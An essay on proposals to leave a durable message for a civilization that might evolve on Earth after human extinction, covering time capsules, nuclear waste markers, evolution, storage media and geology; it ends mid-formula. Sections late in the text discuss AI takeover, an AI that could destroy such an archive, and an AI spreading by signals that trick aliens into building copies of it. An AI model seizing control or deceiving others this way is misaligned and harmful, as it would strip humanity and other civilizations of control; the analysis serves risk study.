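# Leaving messages for a civilization that might follow human extinction

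## The proposal and the earlier messages it resembles

A message to a successor civilization is a durable record that humans would leave on or near Earth in case they die out and another species later builds a technological civilization here. The hope is that its readers would learn from humanity and have a better chance of surviving. The idea belongs to the study of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most work in that field tries to prevent such a catastrophe, whereas the message is meant for readers who would come along after prevention had failed.

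The proposal's best-known advocate is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was working at OpenAI when he discussed it publicly. People were designing long-lasting messages long before his proposal, including time capsules, plaques on spacecraft and warning signs for nuclear waste that should still make sense in ten thousand years.

### Christiano's proposal

Christiano set out the idea in *Sending a message to the future*, posted on his blog, The Sideways View, on 7 June 2018. If humans wipe themselves out, he reasoned, they may not take all other life with them, and a carefully chosen message could help whatever intelligent species comes next. He granted that this sounds a little crazy, but guessed that spending about $10 million on it could reduce the badness of non-AI extinction by roughly 1/300, which would make it competitive with more ordinary ways of reducing extinction risk.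 The estimate covers human extinction from causes such as a pandemic or a war, but not AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals unlike ours gain lasting control of Earth.

The same month, after the mathematician Dan Kane had criticized the original post, Christiano took the practical half of the problem to LessWrong, a discussion forum. *Could we send a message to the distant future?* sets out specific requirements. The sender has between $10 million and $100 million to spend and must encode 100 megabytes, or about 100 million characters of plain text. After 500 million years, a civilization about as sophisticated as humanity was in 1900 should have a better than 25% chance of finding the message. Christiano was willing to relax any of these terms: ten times the money, a tenth of the data, 100 million years instead of 500 million, or a message that only a civilization at our present level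 could find.

Christiano also had a rough design, which Jess Riedel had helped to clarify. The senders would bury perhaps 100 expensive payloads containing the main body of information, and between 10,000 and 100,000 small, cheap map messages showing where the payloads are. Each payload would also contain detailed maps to all the others, so finding one could lead to the rest. Landmarks might also help by drawing a finder's attention to the right spot, though Christiano already suspected that getting anyone to look there would be harder than preserving the data. He offered between $100 and $10,000 for significant contributions to the problem.

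Christiano discussed the idea at greater length fourteen months after the blog post, in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). This was episode 62 of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice to people who want to do good. In the interview with Robert Wiblin, the imagined successors became "lizard people", on the theory that if every animal larger than a lizard died, lizards would probably still have time to evolve into something capable of space travel. Christiano said he had thought about the matter "for some hours" and that nobody had offered to take it on. He did not think it was ready for large funding. He thought someone should first check whether a landmark could work at all, then spend a few months on what to send and how. After about six months, he thought, it should be clear whether the project was good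 value.

The argument needs five things to happen.

1. Whatever kills humanity leaves complex life behind.
2. A successor civilization evolves from what is left.
3. That civilization finds the message while there is still time for it to matter.
4. Its scholars work out what the message means.
5. The civilization does better than it would have done without it.

Each step requires the ones above it, so the probabilities multiply. Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the probabilities of the first four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, and let *d* be the amount by which an understood message raises the successor's chance of long-term survival. If humans go extinct, the message adds *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *d* to the chance that some civilization from Earth survives. The 25% target in the LessWrong specification applies only to *p*₃, so a project could meet it and still achieve very little if a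 reader is unlikely to evolve or would have survived without the message.

The proposal also assumes that a flourishing civilization of another species would be worth something to us. Christiano told Wiblin that he would prefer a human civilization, but that if the choice were lizards or nothing, he would want to help the lizards.

### Time capsules, plaques and discs

The physicist James Benford sorts messages sent across very long times into two kinds, drawing on Gregory Benford's 1999 book *Deep Time*. "Kilroy Was Here" messages are signatures, like the names that people chisel into walls or send into space on compact discs. "High Church" messages preserve a culture's best work so that posterity will remember it. Most famous examples are one or the other, and the senders of both kinds don't much mind what the reader does afterwards.

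The two classic time capsules are High Church. Westinghouse, the electrical company, buried one in New York in 1938 for the coming World's Fair, to be opened in 6939. It holds everyday objects and about ten million words on microfilm. The company sent thousands of copies of a *Book of Record*, which gives the capsule's position and a key to English, to libraries and other institutions. Oglethorpe University in Georgia sealed the Crypt of Civilization in 1940, until 8113, with some 640,000 pages on microfilm and a device for teaching English to whoever opens it. The organizers of both planned for readers who wouldn't know English, but gave less thought to whether there would still be people, libraries and a calendar.

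A message on a spacecraft is safe from erosion and burial, so it can last much longer. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2018), an article on a website about deep-space exploration, describes the plaque aboard the LAGEOS satellite, which shows the arrangement of the continents in the past, present and future. The satellite should re-enter the atmosphere in 8.4 million years. Alexey Turchin, a researcher on global risks, noted in a reply to Christiano in the comments on *Could we send a message to the distant future?* that the astronomer Carl Sagan designed the plaque for the satellite's launch in 1976. Of the space plaques, it is the closest to Christiano's idea because it is meant for Earth's own future, but a reader would learn little from it beyond the fact that somebody once understood continental drift.

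Sagan also led the work on the Voyager records, which NASA launched in 1977 on two probes that are now leaving the solar system. Each is a gold-plated copper disc with 115 images, greetings in 55 languages and about 90 minutes of music, and engravings on its cover explain how to play it. The makers had to think about how to explain themselves to a non-human reader, but they had no way to aim the records at anyone. In 2012, as Turchin also reported, the artist Trevor Paglen put a silicon disc with 100 images aboard the communications satellite EchoStar XVI. The satellite's operators will eventually move it to a "graveyard" orbit above the working satellites, where it could remain for billions of years. It would be visible from the ground, along with many dead satellites that carry no pictures.

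Of these projects, Memory of Mankind comes closest to Christiano's design. It stores ceramic tablets in an Austrian salt mine and hands out small ceramic tokens that carry a map to the site. This is a small version of his arrangement of payloads and map messages. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) review the project in *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon*. Each tablet is a millimeter thick and can hold five million characters. The organizers chose a site that is geologically stable, above sea level and self-sealing, since salt creeps into the gaps that miners leave, and they hope the archive will last a million years. Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that this is long enough to reach a non-human civilization, and they think the tokens are probably too fragile to last millions of years.

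| Message | Intended reader | Time span | Content | How a reader finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse capsule | Humans | 5,000 years | Ten million words, objects | Book held in libraries |
| Crypt of Civilization | Humans | About 6,200 years | 640,000 pages | Known vault at a university |
| LAGEOS plaque | Anyone on Earth | 8.4 million years | Three maps | In orbit or after re-entry |
| Voyager records | Extraterrestrials | A billion years or more | 115 images, speech, music | Chance encounter |
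| EchoStar XVI disc | Anyone able to reach it | Billions of years | 100 images | Satellite visible from Earth |
| Memory of Mankind | Future humans | One million years | Five million characters per tablet | Map tokens |
| Christiano's message | Another species on Earth | 500 million years | 100 megabytes | Map messages and landmarks |

The same review also covers the Long Now Foundation's Rosetta disk and the Arch Mission's quartz archives. The Rosetta disk holds tens of thousands of pages of microscopic text and is expected to last 10,000 years on Earth. It opens with a spiral of shrinking letters, so that a finder with no instructions can see that there is more to read under a microscope. The Arch Mission, which sends its archives out on other people's spacecraft, does mention readers who might evolve millions or billions of years after us. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram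 was troubled by the question of what to put on such an archive when a friend began making quartz discs to scatter around the solar system. In *Showing Off to the Universe*, Wolfram (2018) calls this a deep and in some ways unsolvable problem about knowledge, communication and meaning. He first told the friend that the effort was rather futile, but eventually changed his mind. As his title indicates, the discs were still meant to record what our civilization had achieved.

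### Warnings about nuclear waste

People planning radioactive waste repositories have spent considerable time and public money on messages meant to influence what readers do in the far future. The waste stays dangerous for longer than any government or language has lasted, and someone drilling for oil or water could break into a repository without knowing it was there.

The US Department of Energy convened a Human Interference Task Force to find ways to keep people from disturbing buried nuclear waste. Thomas Sebeok, a leading scholar of semiotics, the study of signs, recalls in *Pandora's Box* (1982) that the engineering company Bechtel hired him as a consultant to the task force shortly after Ronald Reagan became president. In *Reducing the likelihood of future human activities*, the task force concluded that it could make accidental intrusion much less likely, for perhaps thousands of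 years. Its practical advice, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), included a yellow trefoil symbol, duplicate records in several libraries, and a warning against using precious materials, which people would steal. Another suggestion was cartoon panels, perhaps showing a shovel with a line through it.

Sebeok's own report, *Communication Measures to Bridge Ten Millennia*, came out in 1984. Progressive Geographies' *Thomas Sebeok, Umberto Eco and the Semiotics of Nuclear Waste* (2025) traces its commissioning to Bechtel. The report is famous for the "atomic priesthood", an invented religion whose legends would make the burial sites taboo and whose followers would translate its scripture into each new language as the old one died. This is a reasonable response to language change, because no text has to remain readable for 10,000 years if somebody rewrites it every few generations. But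 it depends on there always being people to do the rewriting, so it would not work after human extinction.

The most detailed design is for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, or WIPP, in New Mexico, which holds waste from the American nuclear weapons program in a layer of salt about 657 meters down. Federal rules set a regulatory period of 10,000 years and call for the most permanent markers practicable. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, collects the proposals of thirteen experts. They worked in two teams because nobody can run a 10,000-year experiment and separate groups might disagree in useful ways. Frank Drake and Jon Lomberg, who had both worked on the Voyager records, were on the second team.

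Both teams built on the anthropologist David Givens's four-level scale of messages. A Level I message conveys only that people made something here. Level II adds that it is dangerous. Level III covers what, why, when, where, who and how, and Level IV provides detailed records, maps and diagrams. The first team added a level before the detailed records, making five. It wanted huge, jagged earthworks to convey Level I and part of Level II, so that the place would feel threatening even to someone who could not read the writing there. Stone walls among the earthworks would carry warnings in the six official languages of the United Nations and in Navajo, with blank space for later people to add their own. The fuller account would go on stone slabs in concrete rooms. Most of these rooms would be inside the four tallest mounds, where erosion would expose them at different times. A person could fit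 through each entrance but could not take out an intact slab.

The teams relied heavily on writing. They assumed that ordinary people would be unable to read today's languages after some centuries, but they expected scholars to manage it, because literacy has never disappeared since it first developed about 6,000 years ago and because millions of texts, grammars and dictionaries exist. They were more worried about pictures. When the first team showed people the task force's own waste symbol, some took its downward arrow as an invitation to dig there. The team made an exception for faces, because it thought that expressions of pain, disgust or fear mean the same thing to everyone.

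The best-known words in the report are probably "This place is not a place of honor". They come from a passage that the first team wrote to describe what the *shape* of the place should convey without any language, though it circulates widely as the site's inscription, and Wiblin read it out as such on the podcast. The inscription that the team drafted for the walls is much plainer. It gives the size and depth of the buried waste, explains that invisible energy from it can harm living things, and tells the reader not to drill or dig. *Excerpts from Expert Judgement on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion*, a web page that reproduces parts of the report, includes this inscription.

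Wiblin thought that any future civilization would find the famous text irresistible. Readers who knew nothing of radiation would think the site was religious and be more likely to dig there than if it were unmarked. He was wrong about what the text was for, but his worry still applies, since a landscape of giant thorns or lightning-shaped mounds is at least as intriguing as a paragraph. Experts had raised the same concern. Before the marker teams met, Sandia asked four other teams to imagine the societies that might live near WIPP, and two of them recommended leaving the site unmarked so as not to attract the curious. *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude?*, a report from that exercise by Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues, works through scenarios of accidental intrusion as a basis for the warnings. The second marker team rejected the advice to leave the site unmarked because companies already mine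 and drill for oil in the area, so the site would be unlikely to stay undisturbed. The first team, which had studied past failures, rejected frightening guardian figures because tomb robbers have always ignored them. It also rejected exaggerated threats, because once a visitor touched a stone and survived, people would stop believing the other warnings.

According to Sandia National Laboratories' abstract of the report (1993), the experts thought the markers would become less effective over time, and that a system able to last 10,000 years needed more study before anyone built it. The design magazine Nightingale describes the WIPP markers as not yet active. Elsewhere the emphasis has moved from monuments towards records. The Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ran an international program on the memory of repositories from 2011 to 2018.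 It settled on a combination of methods, including a short "key information file" for wide distribution and a larger set of essential records for specialists. This again combines many copies of something small with a few copies of something large, but here the copies are kept in archives, which depend on archivists to maintain them.

### A different reader

Wiblin's objection is that a waste marker could make people curious enough to dig. For Christiano's purpose, this is a reason to use such a marker, because a message to a successor civilization fails if it doesn't make anyone curious enough to dig.

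Much else in the WIPP design is of little use to Christiano because it relies on human readers. The thorns and spikes are meant to suggest wounds to a body like ours, the horrified faces depend on readers having faces like ours, and the inscriptions depend on an unbroken tradition of scholarship. Wiblin mentioned the plan to write the warning in many living languages, and Christiano replied that this was not an option here. The repetition, the mix of simple and complex messages and the scientific diagrams might carry over. The message would also have to last five hundred million years, which is 50,000 times the horizon of the WIPP markers, 500 times that of Memory of Mankind, and long enough for the ground around a marker to cease to exist.

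Christiano complained on the podcast that people who discuss very long-term messages usually imagine far shorter periods and give little thought to what they want to say. That seems fair for the plaques and capsules. It is less fair to the WIPP teams, who argued over almost every word, but they only wanted readers to leave the site alone. Christiano wanted a civilization to dig up the message, study it for years, and then run its institutions and choose its technologies differently.

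In 2018, the year of Christiano's blog post, Turchin and Denkenberger proposed an archive on the Moon for a non-human civilization that might arise in about 100 million years. Like Christiano, they wanted to tell it how humanity had died so that it might avoid the same end. But they would also ask the finders to bring our species back, and the archive would hold human DNA and recordings of human life for that purpose. They describe the arrangement as a trade between two civilizations that never meet. In Christiano's estimate, the benefit is the successor's own survival, whether or not it revives us.

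## Who would be left to read it

Whether the message is a gift or half of a trade, it needs a recipient, and who that might be depends largely on what killed us. A disease that infected only humans would leave the rest of the living world much as it is, while a war or an asteroid might leave mainly small animals. An AI that took control of the planet could prevent any successor from emerging.

### If the lizards survive

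In the episode by Wiblin and Harris, Christiano chose lizards because he thought they were about the smallest survivors that would be a safe choice. Lizards are fairly big and fairly smart, so they are already most of the way to a spacefaring species, whereas a planet with only plants might run out of time before one evolved. He thought the lizards' descendants would more likely than not reach space, but he called this a very hard question and didn't use a model to answer it. Earth's history gives his view some support. The animals that survived the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs were mostly small, and about 66 million years later the descendants of some of them reached space.

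The guess depends on the lizards surviving, and Christiano was much less hopeful about that. He thought that if humans went extinct now, we would probably take most of Earth's ecosystem with us. Eight billion of us are spread across every continent, many with stored food and shelter, so only an extraordinarily severe disaster could kill everyone, and it would probably be bad for other large animals too. Christiano could think of a few possible exceptions: climate change (if it could kill everyone at all), a really brutal collapse of civilization, and some kinds of bioterrorism.

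Turchin and Denkenberger expect readers in one of two periods. Roughly 10,000 years from now, the readers might be human descendants of people who survived a collapse, and underground bunkers could preserve an archive for them. Roughly 100 million years from now, the readers would come from a completely different lineage, and only they would be a successor civilization. Turchin and Denkenberger consider a date in between less probable because it would require a catastrophe that killed humans but spared the other great apes. A pandemic might do that, although many dangerous pathogens, such as flu viruses, can also infect other species. Our last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived several million years ago, so a message to the apes' descendants might need to last only a hundredth as long as the one Christiano had in mind.

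Turchin and Denkenberger left two considerations out of their analysis because these only lower the project's chances and do not make it impossible. The first is that Earth's past may make large natural catastrophes look rarer than they are, since nobody evolves to study the record of a planet where one ended complex life. The second is that if planets commonly produced another civilization after losing one, it would be a little surprising to find ourselves in the first. The fact that the project remains possible is a fair reason to keep working on it, but any estimate of its value has to include both considerations.

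### How much time is left

The Sun brightens as it ages, which warms the Earth. In a warmer climate, rain weathers silicate rock faster, and the reaction removes carbon dioxide from the air. This keeps the temperature down, but eventually it leaves plants too little carbon dioxide to grow. Turchin and Denkenberger used an estimate that this shortage will end complex life in 600 million years. They noted that about as much time has passed since the Cambrian explosion, when most kinds of animals first appeared, and judged it long enough for another intelligent species to evolve.

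Newer estimates are longer. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argue that weathering may depend only weakly on temperature. If so, carbon dioxide would fall much less, and land plants could last between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years, until the heat killed them. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, reached similar figures with a three-dimensional climate model, which warms less under a brighter Sun than the simpler models earlier researchers used. They found that even if weathering does respond strongly to temperature, plants with the same kind of photosynthesis as maize could survive for 1.35 billion years, and any that can live on one part per million of carbon dioxide could survive for 1.84 billion.

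Volcanoes could shorten this span by releasing their gases unevenly. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) gives a likely remaining span of at least a billion years, but a significant probability of an earlier end if the climate system fluctuates as much as it has over the past billion years. All of these estimates are for plants. Large animals might die out sooner if the average temperature were 50°C or if plants were barely surviving. Still, even the 600-million-year estimate is long enough for Christiano's 500-million-year target, and the biology is much more uncertain than the climate.

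### Whether intelligence would evolve again

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought the search for intelligent aliens was hopeless. He argued that only humans, of some 50 billion species on Earth, had evolved intelligence, so its probability must be low. Carl Sagan replied that an outcome can be likely if many paths lead to it, even if each path is unlikely. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) recount this exchange in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, then try to learn more from the evolutionary record by asking when the important transitions happened.

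They build on an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Intelligent life took more than 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and the planet may have only about 1 billion habitable years left. The Sun's aging depends on nuclear physics and the pace of evolution depends on biology, so there is no obvious reason for the two timescales to be so close. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves on a young planet. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late. Any observers must live on one of those few. Carter concluded that our ancestors had got through one or more "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable.

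On this model, if there were *n* hard steps, about 1/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period should remain after the last one. If one billion years remain out of 5.2 billion, the estimate is about four steps. If 1.8 billion years remain, it falls to two or three, which is why Graham and colleagues think a longer-lived biosphere may mean fewer hard steps.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose four candidate steps in advance, the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence, and estimated how long each should take on average. They first treated every order of magnitude for the average wait as equally likely, up to ten billion billion years. They then updated on the fossil dates, correcting for the fact that nobody could have observed a failure. With only two steps, life and intelligence, they assigned more than 90% of the probability to rates that give intelligence less than a 1% chance of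 appearing in Earth's lifetime. With three or four steps, the figure was about 99%.

That is the chance of going from a lifeless planet to people, but the lizards already have complex cells, sex and brains, so only the last transition would have to happen again. If that transition happens at a constant rate, with an average wait of *β*, the chance that it happens in the remaining time *T* is 1 − e^(−*T*/*β*).

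| Average wait for a technological species | 600 million years left | 1 billion years left | 1.8 billion years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million years | 83% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1 billion years | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| 10 billion years | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| 100 billion years | 0.6% | 1% | 1.8% |

The wait in the top row is roughly the time between early land vertebrates and us. Tripling the time left can at most triple the chance of a reader, but the average wait is uncertain by many orders of magnitude. With 600 million years left, Christiano's "more likely than not" requires an average wait of less than about 870 million years.

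So a great deal depends on whether the last step was hard. Carter thought it was. His two hard steps were the genetic code and the final development of the human brain, so cutting the number of steps to two doesn't necessarily improve the lizards' chances. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language. It conjectures that in each case a code and the machinery for interpreting it have to develop together, because neither is any use alone, and that evolution has only a narrow path to a stable combination. Linguists and biologists disagree about how language evolved. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if it needed a particular set of mutations that were useless on their own, the odds against it could be enormous. Some researchers think natural selection built language up gradually, as it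 did the eye, in which case it might well do so again.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps and attribute our late arrival to the state of the planet. Judging by the highest human settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen has reliably been that high for only about the last 400 million years, or roughly 9% of Earth's history, but a successor would not have to wait for it to rise.

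Mills and colleagues also suggest why there is only one technological species. Several human-like species may have been developing toward technology, and ours may have "pulled up the ladder" by taking over the niche and driving the others, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction. If so, our own extinction would reopen the niche. But Neanderthals were close cousins who shared most of our evolutionary history, including any lucky accidents in it, so they are weak evidence for what lizards could become. Crows and octopuses are better evidence because they evolved intelligence independently. Mills and colleagues also cite a comparative study that found no higher cognitive ability in humans without some precursor in other animals. Still, neither crows nor octopuses have come close to metalworking or writing, and a species would need at least those abilities to dig up an archive and decipher it.

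Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried adding oxygen to their model. In one version, the last two transitions could happen only once there was enough oxygen, and intelligence also required vertebrates living on land. This made fast rates much more plausible, but over 60% of the probability still went to rates that give intelligent life less than one chance in a trillion. Much of that comes from their starting assumptions. The fossil record can rule out very fast rates, but it fits an average wait of a trillion years about as well as one a thousand times longer. The result therefore depends on the longest wait they chose to consider, and they acknowledge that this limit was arbitrary.

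Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also assume that our own existence is no evidence of how common intelligence is. Some philosophers hold that we should favor hypotheses on which more observers exist, a rule known as the self-indication assumption. Under that rule, the model favors fast rates. They are wary of the rule because it would also make a huge or infinite universe practically certain before any astronomical observations. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) makes the milder claim that our appearance near the end of Earth's habitable period is weak evidence that life rarely develops intelligence, and that this probably holds however broadly or narrowly one defines intelligence.

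Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and its supporters have not shown that the last step was hard. Christiano's guess is reasonable if intelligent animals tend to become technological when they have a few hundred million years to do it. But this has happened only once, in our own lineage, and we would find ourselves in such a lineage however rare they are. Even if lizards survive, it seems safer to put the chance of it happening again below a half.

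### If an AI takes over

Unlike a pandemic or a war, an AI takeover would leave something in control of Earth, and it would be well placed to find the message. The senders would have scattered thousands of maps to the payloads, and the AI would probably have their planning documents as well. It could dig up and destroy the archive, but the plan could fail even if the AI ignored the archive. A successor needs tens or hundreds of millions of years of undisturbed evolution, and an AI that used the land, sunlight or oceans for its own purposes could unintentionally prevent that. If some animal did begin to make tools, the AI could stop it, or could already have claimed everything a new civilization might want, including the rest of the solar system.

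This is why Christiano's estimate leaves AI takeover out. He told Wiblin that humanity was "much, much more likely" to survive and end up pursuing the wrong goals than to go extinct, so by his account the message addresses the less likely failure. People could presumably end up with the wrong goals without AI, but Christiano considered AI that doesn't do what people want to be one of the main ways the long-term future could go badly.

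A buried message is no hedge against an AI that can keep itself running, but it could still be useful if an AI system helped to kill everyone, say by designing a pathogen, and then broke down because nobody was left to maintain its power supply. The AI would never have gained lasting control, and any surviving animals would have the planet to themselves.

### A warning to other planets

A message that has already left Earth is harder for an AI to destroy. In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (November 2025), the economist James Miller proposed broadcasting one by radio. He feared that a hostile AI would spread fastest by transmitting signals that trick distant civilizations into building copies of it. The message would warn them that Earth might soon produce such an AI, and advise them not to run or build anything from our signals until they had somehow checked who was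 sending them. Existing transmitters could send it toward nearby stars, and perhaps toward sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away.

Miller thought the warning might also protect us by making a takeover less attractive to the AI. Suppose a takeover succeeds with probability *s* and is then worth *V* to the AI, failure is worth nothing, and continuing to cooperate with humans is worth *C*. The AI gains by trying only if *sV* is greater than *C*. If the warning leads aliens to ignore signals from Earth, the AI has to send ships, which are slower, so *V* falls. Miller also wanted to ask the aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, which would give it a reason to keep us alive. He claimed only that the chance of a takeover would fall slightly, and even that seems optimistic. The warning matters only if the AI's decision is close and the AI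 believes there are aliens who can hear the warning and would otherwise fall for the trick.

One commenter doubted that a signal could reach Andromeda and asked whether the aliens would need an antenna the size of a solar system. Another asked whether a civilization with exactly our technology at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, could pick it up. The replies assumed that advanced civilizations have larger receivers, and nobody worked out how much energy the signal would require.

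Distance also affects how much warning the aliens would get. A ship traveling to Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after the message. One supporter thought this was long enough to prepare defenses, but a critic answered that light would take about that long just to cross the galaxy and return. It is harder to answer the objection that the warning would be redundant, since a civilization that can receive our signal from so far away has probably aligned its own AI already, or is one. Another commenter estimated that a civilization has only a couple of centuries between inventing radio and either destroying itself or growing wiser, so the signal would have to arrive within that period. Assuming bigger receivers solves the energy problem, but the aliens able to build them are those who least need the warning. The message could also endanger less advanced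 aliens by giving them the idea of building an artificial mind.

People have also written open letters to a future AI, hoping to persuade it to treat humanity well. The AI they address might cause our extinction, whereas Christiano's message is meant to inform whoever comes after we are extinct.

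## Whether a message could last, be found and be understood

If another civilization evolves, it still has to find the message. Christiano wanted a 100-megabyte message to last 500 million years and then be found by a civilization like ours was in 1900. Storing the data looks easier than getting anyone to find it, as he suspected.

### Storing the data

A hundred million characters, each a hundredth of a millimeter across, would fit on 100 square centimeters, less than the area of a postcard. A good microscope of 1900 could show characters of that size clearly. Christiano thought that etching them in stone and burying the stone properly would probably be enough.

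De Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium*, sealed tungsten patterns inside silicon nitride, a hard ceramic. In their model, a bit is lost when heat pushes it over an energy barrier Δ*E*. The average time before that happens is *τ* = (1/*f*₀)e^(Δ*E*/*kT*), where *T* is the temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *f*₀ is the number of attempts per second, about a billion. Because this time grows exponentially with the barrier, storing data for a billion years instead of a million only requires raising the barrier from 63*kT* to 70*kT*.

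By the same formula, an hour in an oven can simulate a very long time at room temperature. Lines of tungsten were undamaged after an hour at 200°C, which by this model means they would last a million years, and further tests at up to 575°C did no visible damage. A second sample, patterned with square barcodes, became harder to read because its top layer cracked. The tests covered only heat, but a buried disk also has to withstand groundwater and the weight of rock.

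Glass has had more attention recently. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, which Microsoft's Project Silica team published in February 2026, describes a 12-centimeter square of glass that holds 4.8 terabytes, or 48,000 copies of Christiano's message. The team also wrote data in borosilicate, the cheap glass used for oven doors, which holds 2 terabytes (Project Silica, 2026). Heating tests suggest that the glass would last over 10,000 years at 290°C, according to Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026). It should last longer at room temperature, but Nature Asia notes that the estimate leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion. Researchers at Southampton claim a much longer life for pure silica glass, 13.8 billion years at 190°C, according to Ceramic Tech Today's *Nanostructured glass eternally stores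 high volumes of data in 5D*.

None of this glass would suit a finder with only the technology of 1900. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology* explains that the company's method for borosilicate glass uses a machine-learning model to tell neighboring marks apart. Without such a model, the finder would see only a slightly cloudy tile. Glass also tends to crystallize over geological time. In Scientific American's *Can a Time Capsule Outlast Geology?*, Steve Holland of the University of Georgia, one of two geoscientists asked what they would use instead, chose zircon, a mineral whose oldest grains have lasted almost 4.4 billion years. Etching such a crystal with letters large enough to see under a microscope would be a reasonable way to store 100 megabytes, but not terabytes.

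### What happens to the ground

In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) reversed Christiano's question and asked whether we would know if an industrial civilization had existed on Earth many millions of years ago. They strongly doubt that one did. The oldest large land surface still exposed, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. Sediment on the ocean floor goes back only about 170 million years, because the crust beneath it sinks into the mantle. People have found only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaur skeletons. Schmidt and Frank concluded that we would be unlikely to find any object or fossil from a civilization older than about 4 million years, and Christiano's message has to last 125 times as long.

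Chemical traces of our civilization would outlast its buildings. In ocean sediment, the industrial age will probably appear as a layer a few centimeters thick, with unusual carbon isotope ratios, extra metals and perhaps plastics. A large nuclear war would add plutonium-244, which has a half-life of 80.8 million years, so about 1.4% would remain after 500 million years. But most of these signs resemble those of natural events, such as a sudden warming 56 million years ago, and later geologists could easily mistake the layer for evidence of another such event. Even if they identified it correctly, the layer would cover the whole planet, so it wouldn't show them where to dig for a message.

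Schmidt and Frank considered what a civilization leaves behind by accident. People who want their message to be found can choose a better place for it, but the places that protect an object also hide it. Holland told Scientific American that a capsule sealed in a borehole in the middle of a stable continent would be safe, but that nobody would ever find it. Near the surface, erosion would destroy it. At Holland's office in Georgia, 10 to 15 kilometers of overlying rock have eroded since the Appalachians formed. To survive and resurface as a fossil does, the capsule has to be placed in a basin that is sinking and filling with sediment, and only 16% of the land today is in such basins. Much later, the rock has to rise and wear away until the capsule is exposed, and somebody has to find it within perhaps a few decades, before it wears away too.

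Holland would try leaving a message in a deep lake in the East African rift. Hannah Sophia Davies, a tectonics researcher at the Free University of Berlin, worried that a new ocean would open there. She preferred Namibia, which may rise into a mountain range when Africa meets the Americas in about 250 million years. By then the middle of that supercontinent could be 50 to 60°C for months at a time. Forecasts of where the continents will go become unreliable at about the same date, which is halfway to Christiano's target. Over 100 million years, the shorter period he was willing to accept, a sender could make an educated guess about which rocks will be rising.

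### Payloads and maps

Christiano proposed overcoming bad odds by sending a great many messages. If each of *N* map messages has the same small chance *q* of being found, independently of the others, the chance that someone finds at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. To reach Christiano's 25% target, each map needs a chance of about 1 in 35,000 if there are 10,000 maps, or 1 in 350,000 if there are 100,000. Adding maps lowers the chance each one needs, which explains why he wanted them to be cheap. Whoever finds a map will know where to look for the payloads, so these can be buried deep underground.

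In practice the maps wouldn't be independent, since one ice sheet or collision of continents could destroy thousands of them. Latitude and longitude will be useless once the plates have moved, so a map has to give the payload's position relative to something that moves with it, such as the outline of a rock formation. Christiano was unsure how badly ground movement would distort even short distances. *Could we send a message to the distant future?* also suggests putting messages in the ruins of big cities, whose unusual materials might leave a visible mark if sediment covers them.

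Scattering maps also conflicts with using zircon. Davies pointed out that a zircon grain can survive when its mountain erodes, so people might find it downstream or on a coast, and an unnatural mix of isotopes would show that somebody made it. But a grain that has traveled a thousand kilometers no longer marks where to dig. Its finder could learn that we existed, and maybe which continent to search.

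### The Kursk landmark

According to Christiano in the episode by Wiblin and Harris, the leading proposal for a landmark was Jan Kulveit's, which would use the Kursk Magnetic Anomaly in western Russia. This huge body of iron ore disturbs compass readings, and people had noticed the effect by 1773. It lies on a craton, an old, stable block of continental crust that plate tectonics has not recycled. Any industrial civilization will want iron, so it will probably survey the place and dig there. The senders would bury large magnets at the points a surveyor would find most interesting, such as the peak of the anomaly, and put the payloads in deep mines nearby, with directions measured from the magnets.

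Christiano asked how large a magnet would have to be. A reply in the LessWrong thread estimated that a 1-meter sphere of magnetite, a cheap iron ore, would change Earth's field by more than 10% at a distance of 100 meters. This is wrong by a factor of about 100,000. The reply gives magnetite a susceptibility, meaning how strongly it magnetizes in an outside field, of 1 to 5.6 million. That looks like a misreading of a table in millionths, because the real value is about 1 to 6 in SI units. For a sphere of radius *a* and susceptibility *χ*, the largest disturbance at distance *r*, as a fraction of Earth's field, is

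Δ*B*/*B* = [2*χ*/(*χ* + 3)] × (*a*/*r*)³.

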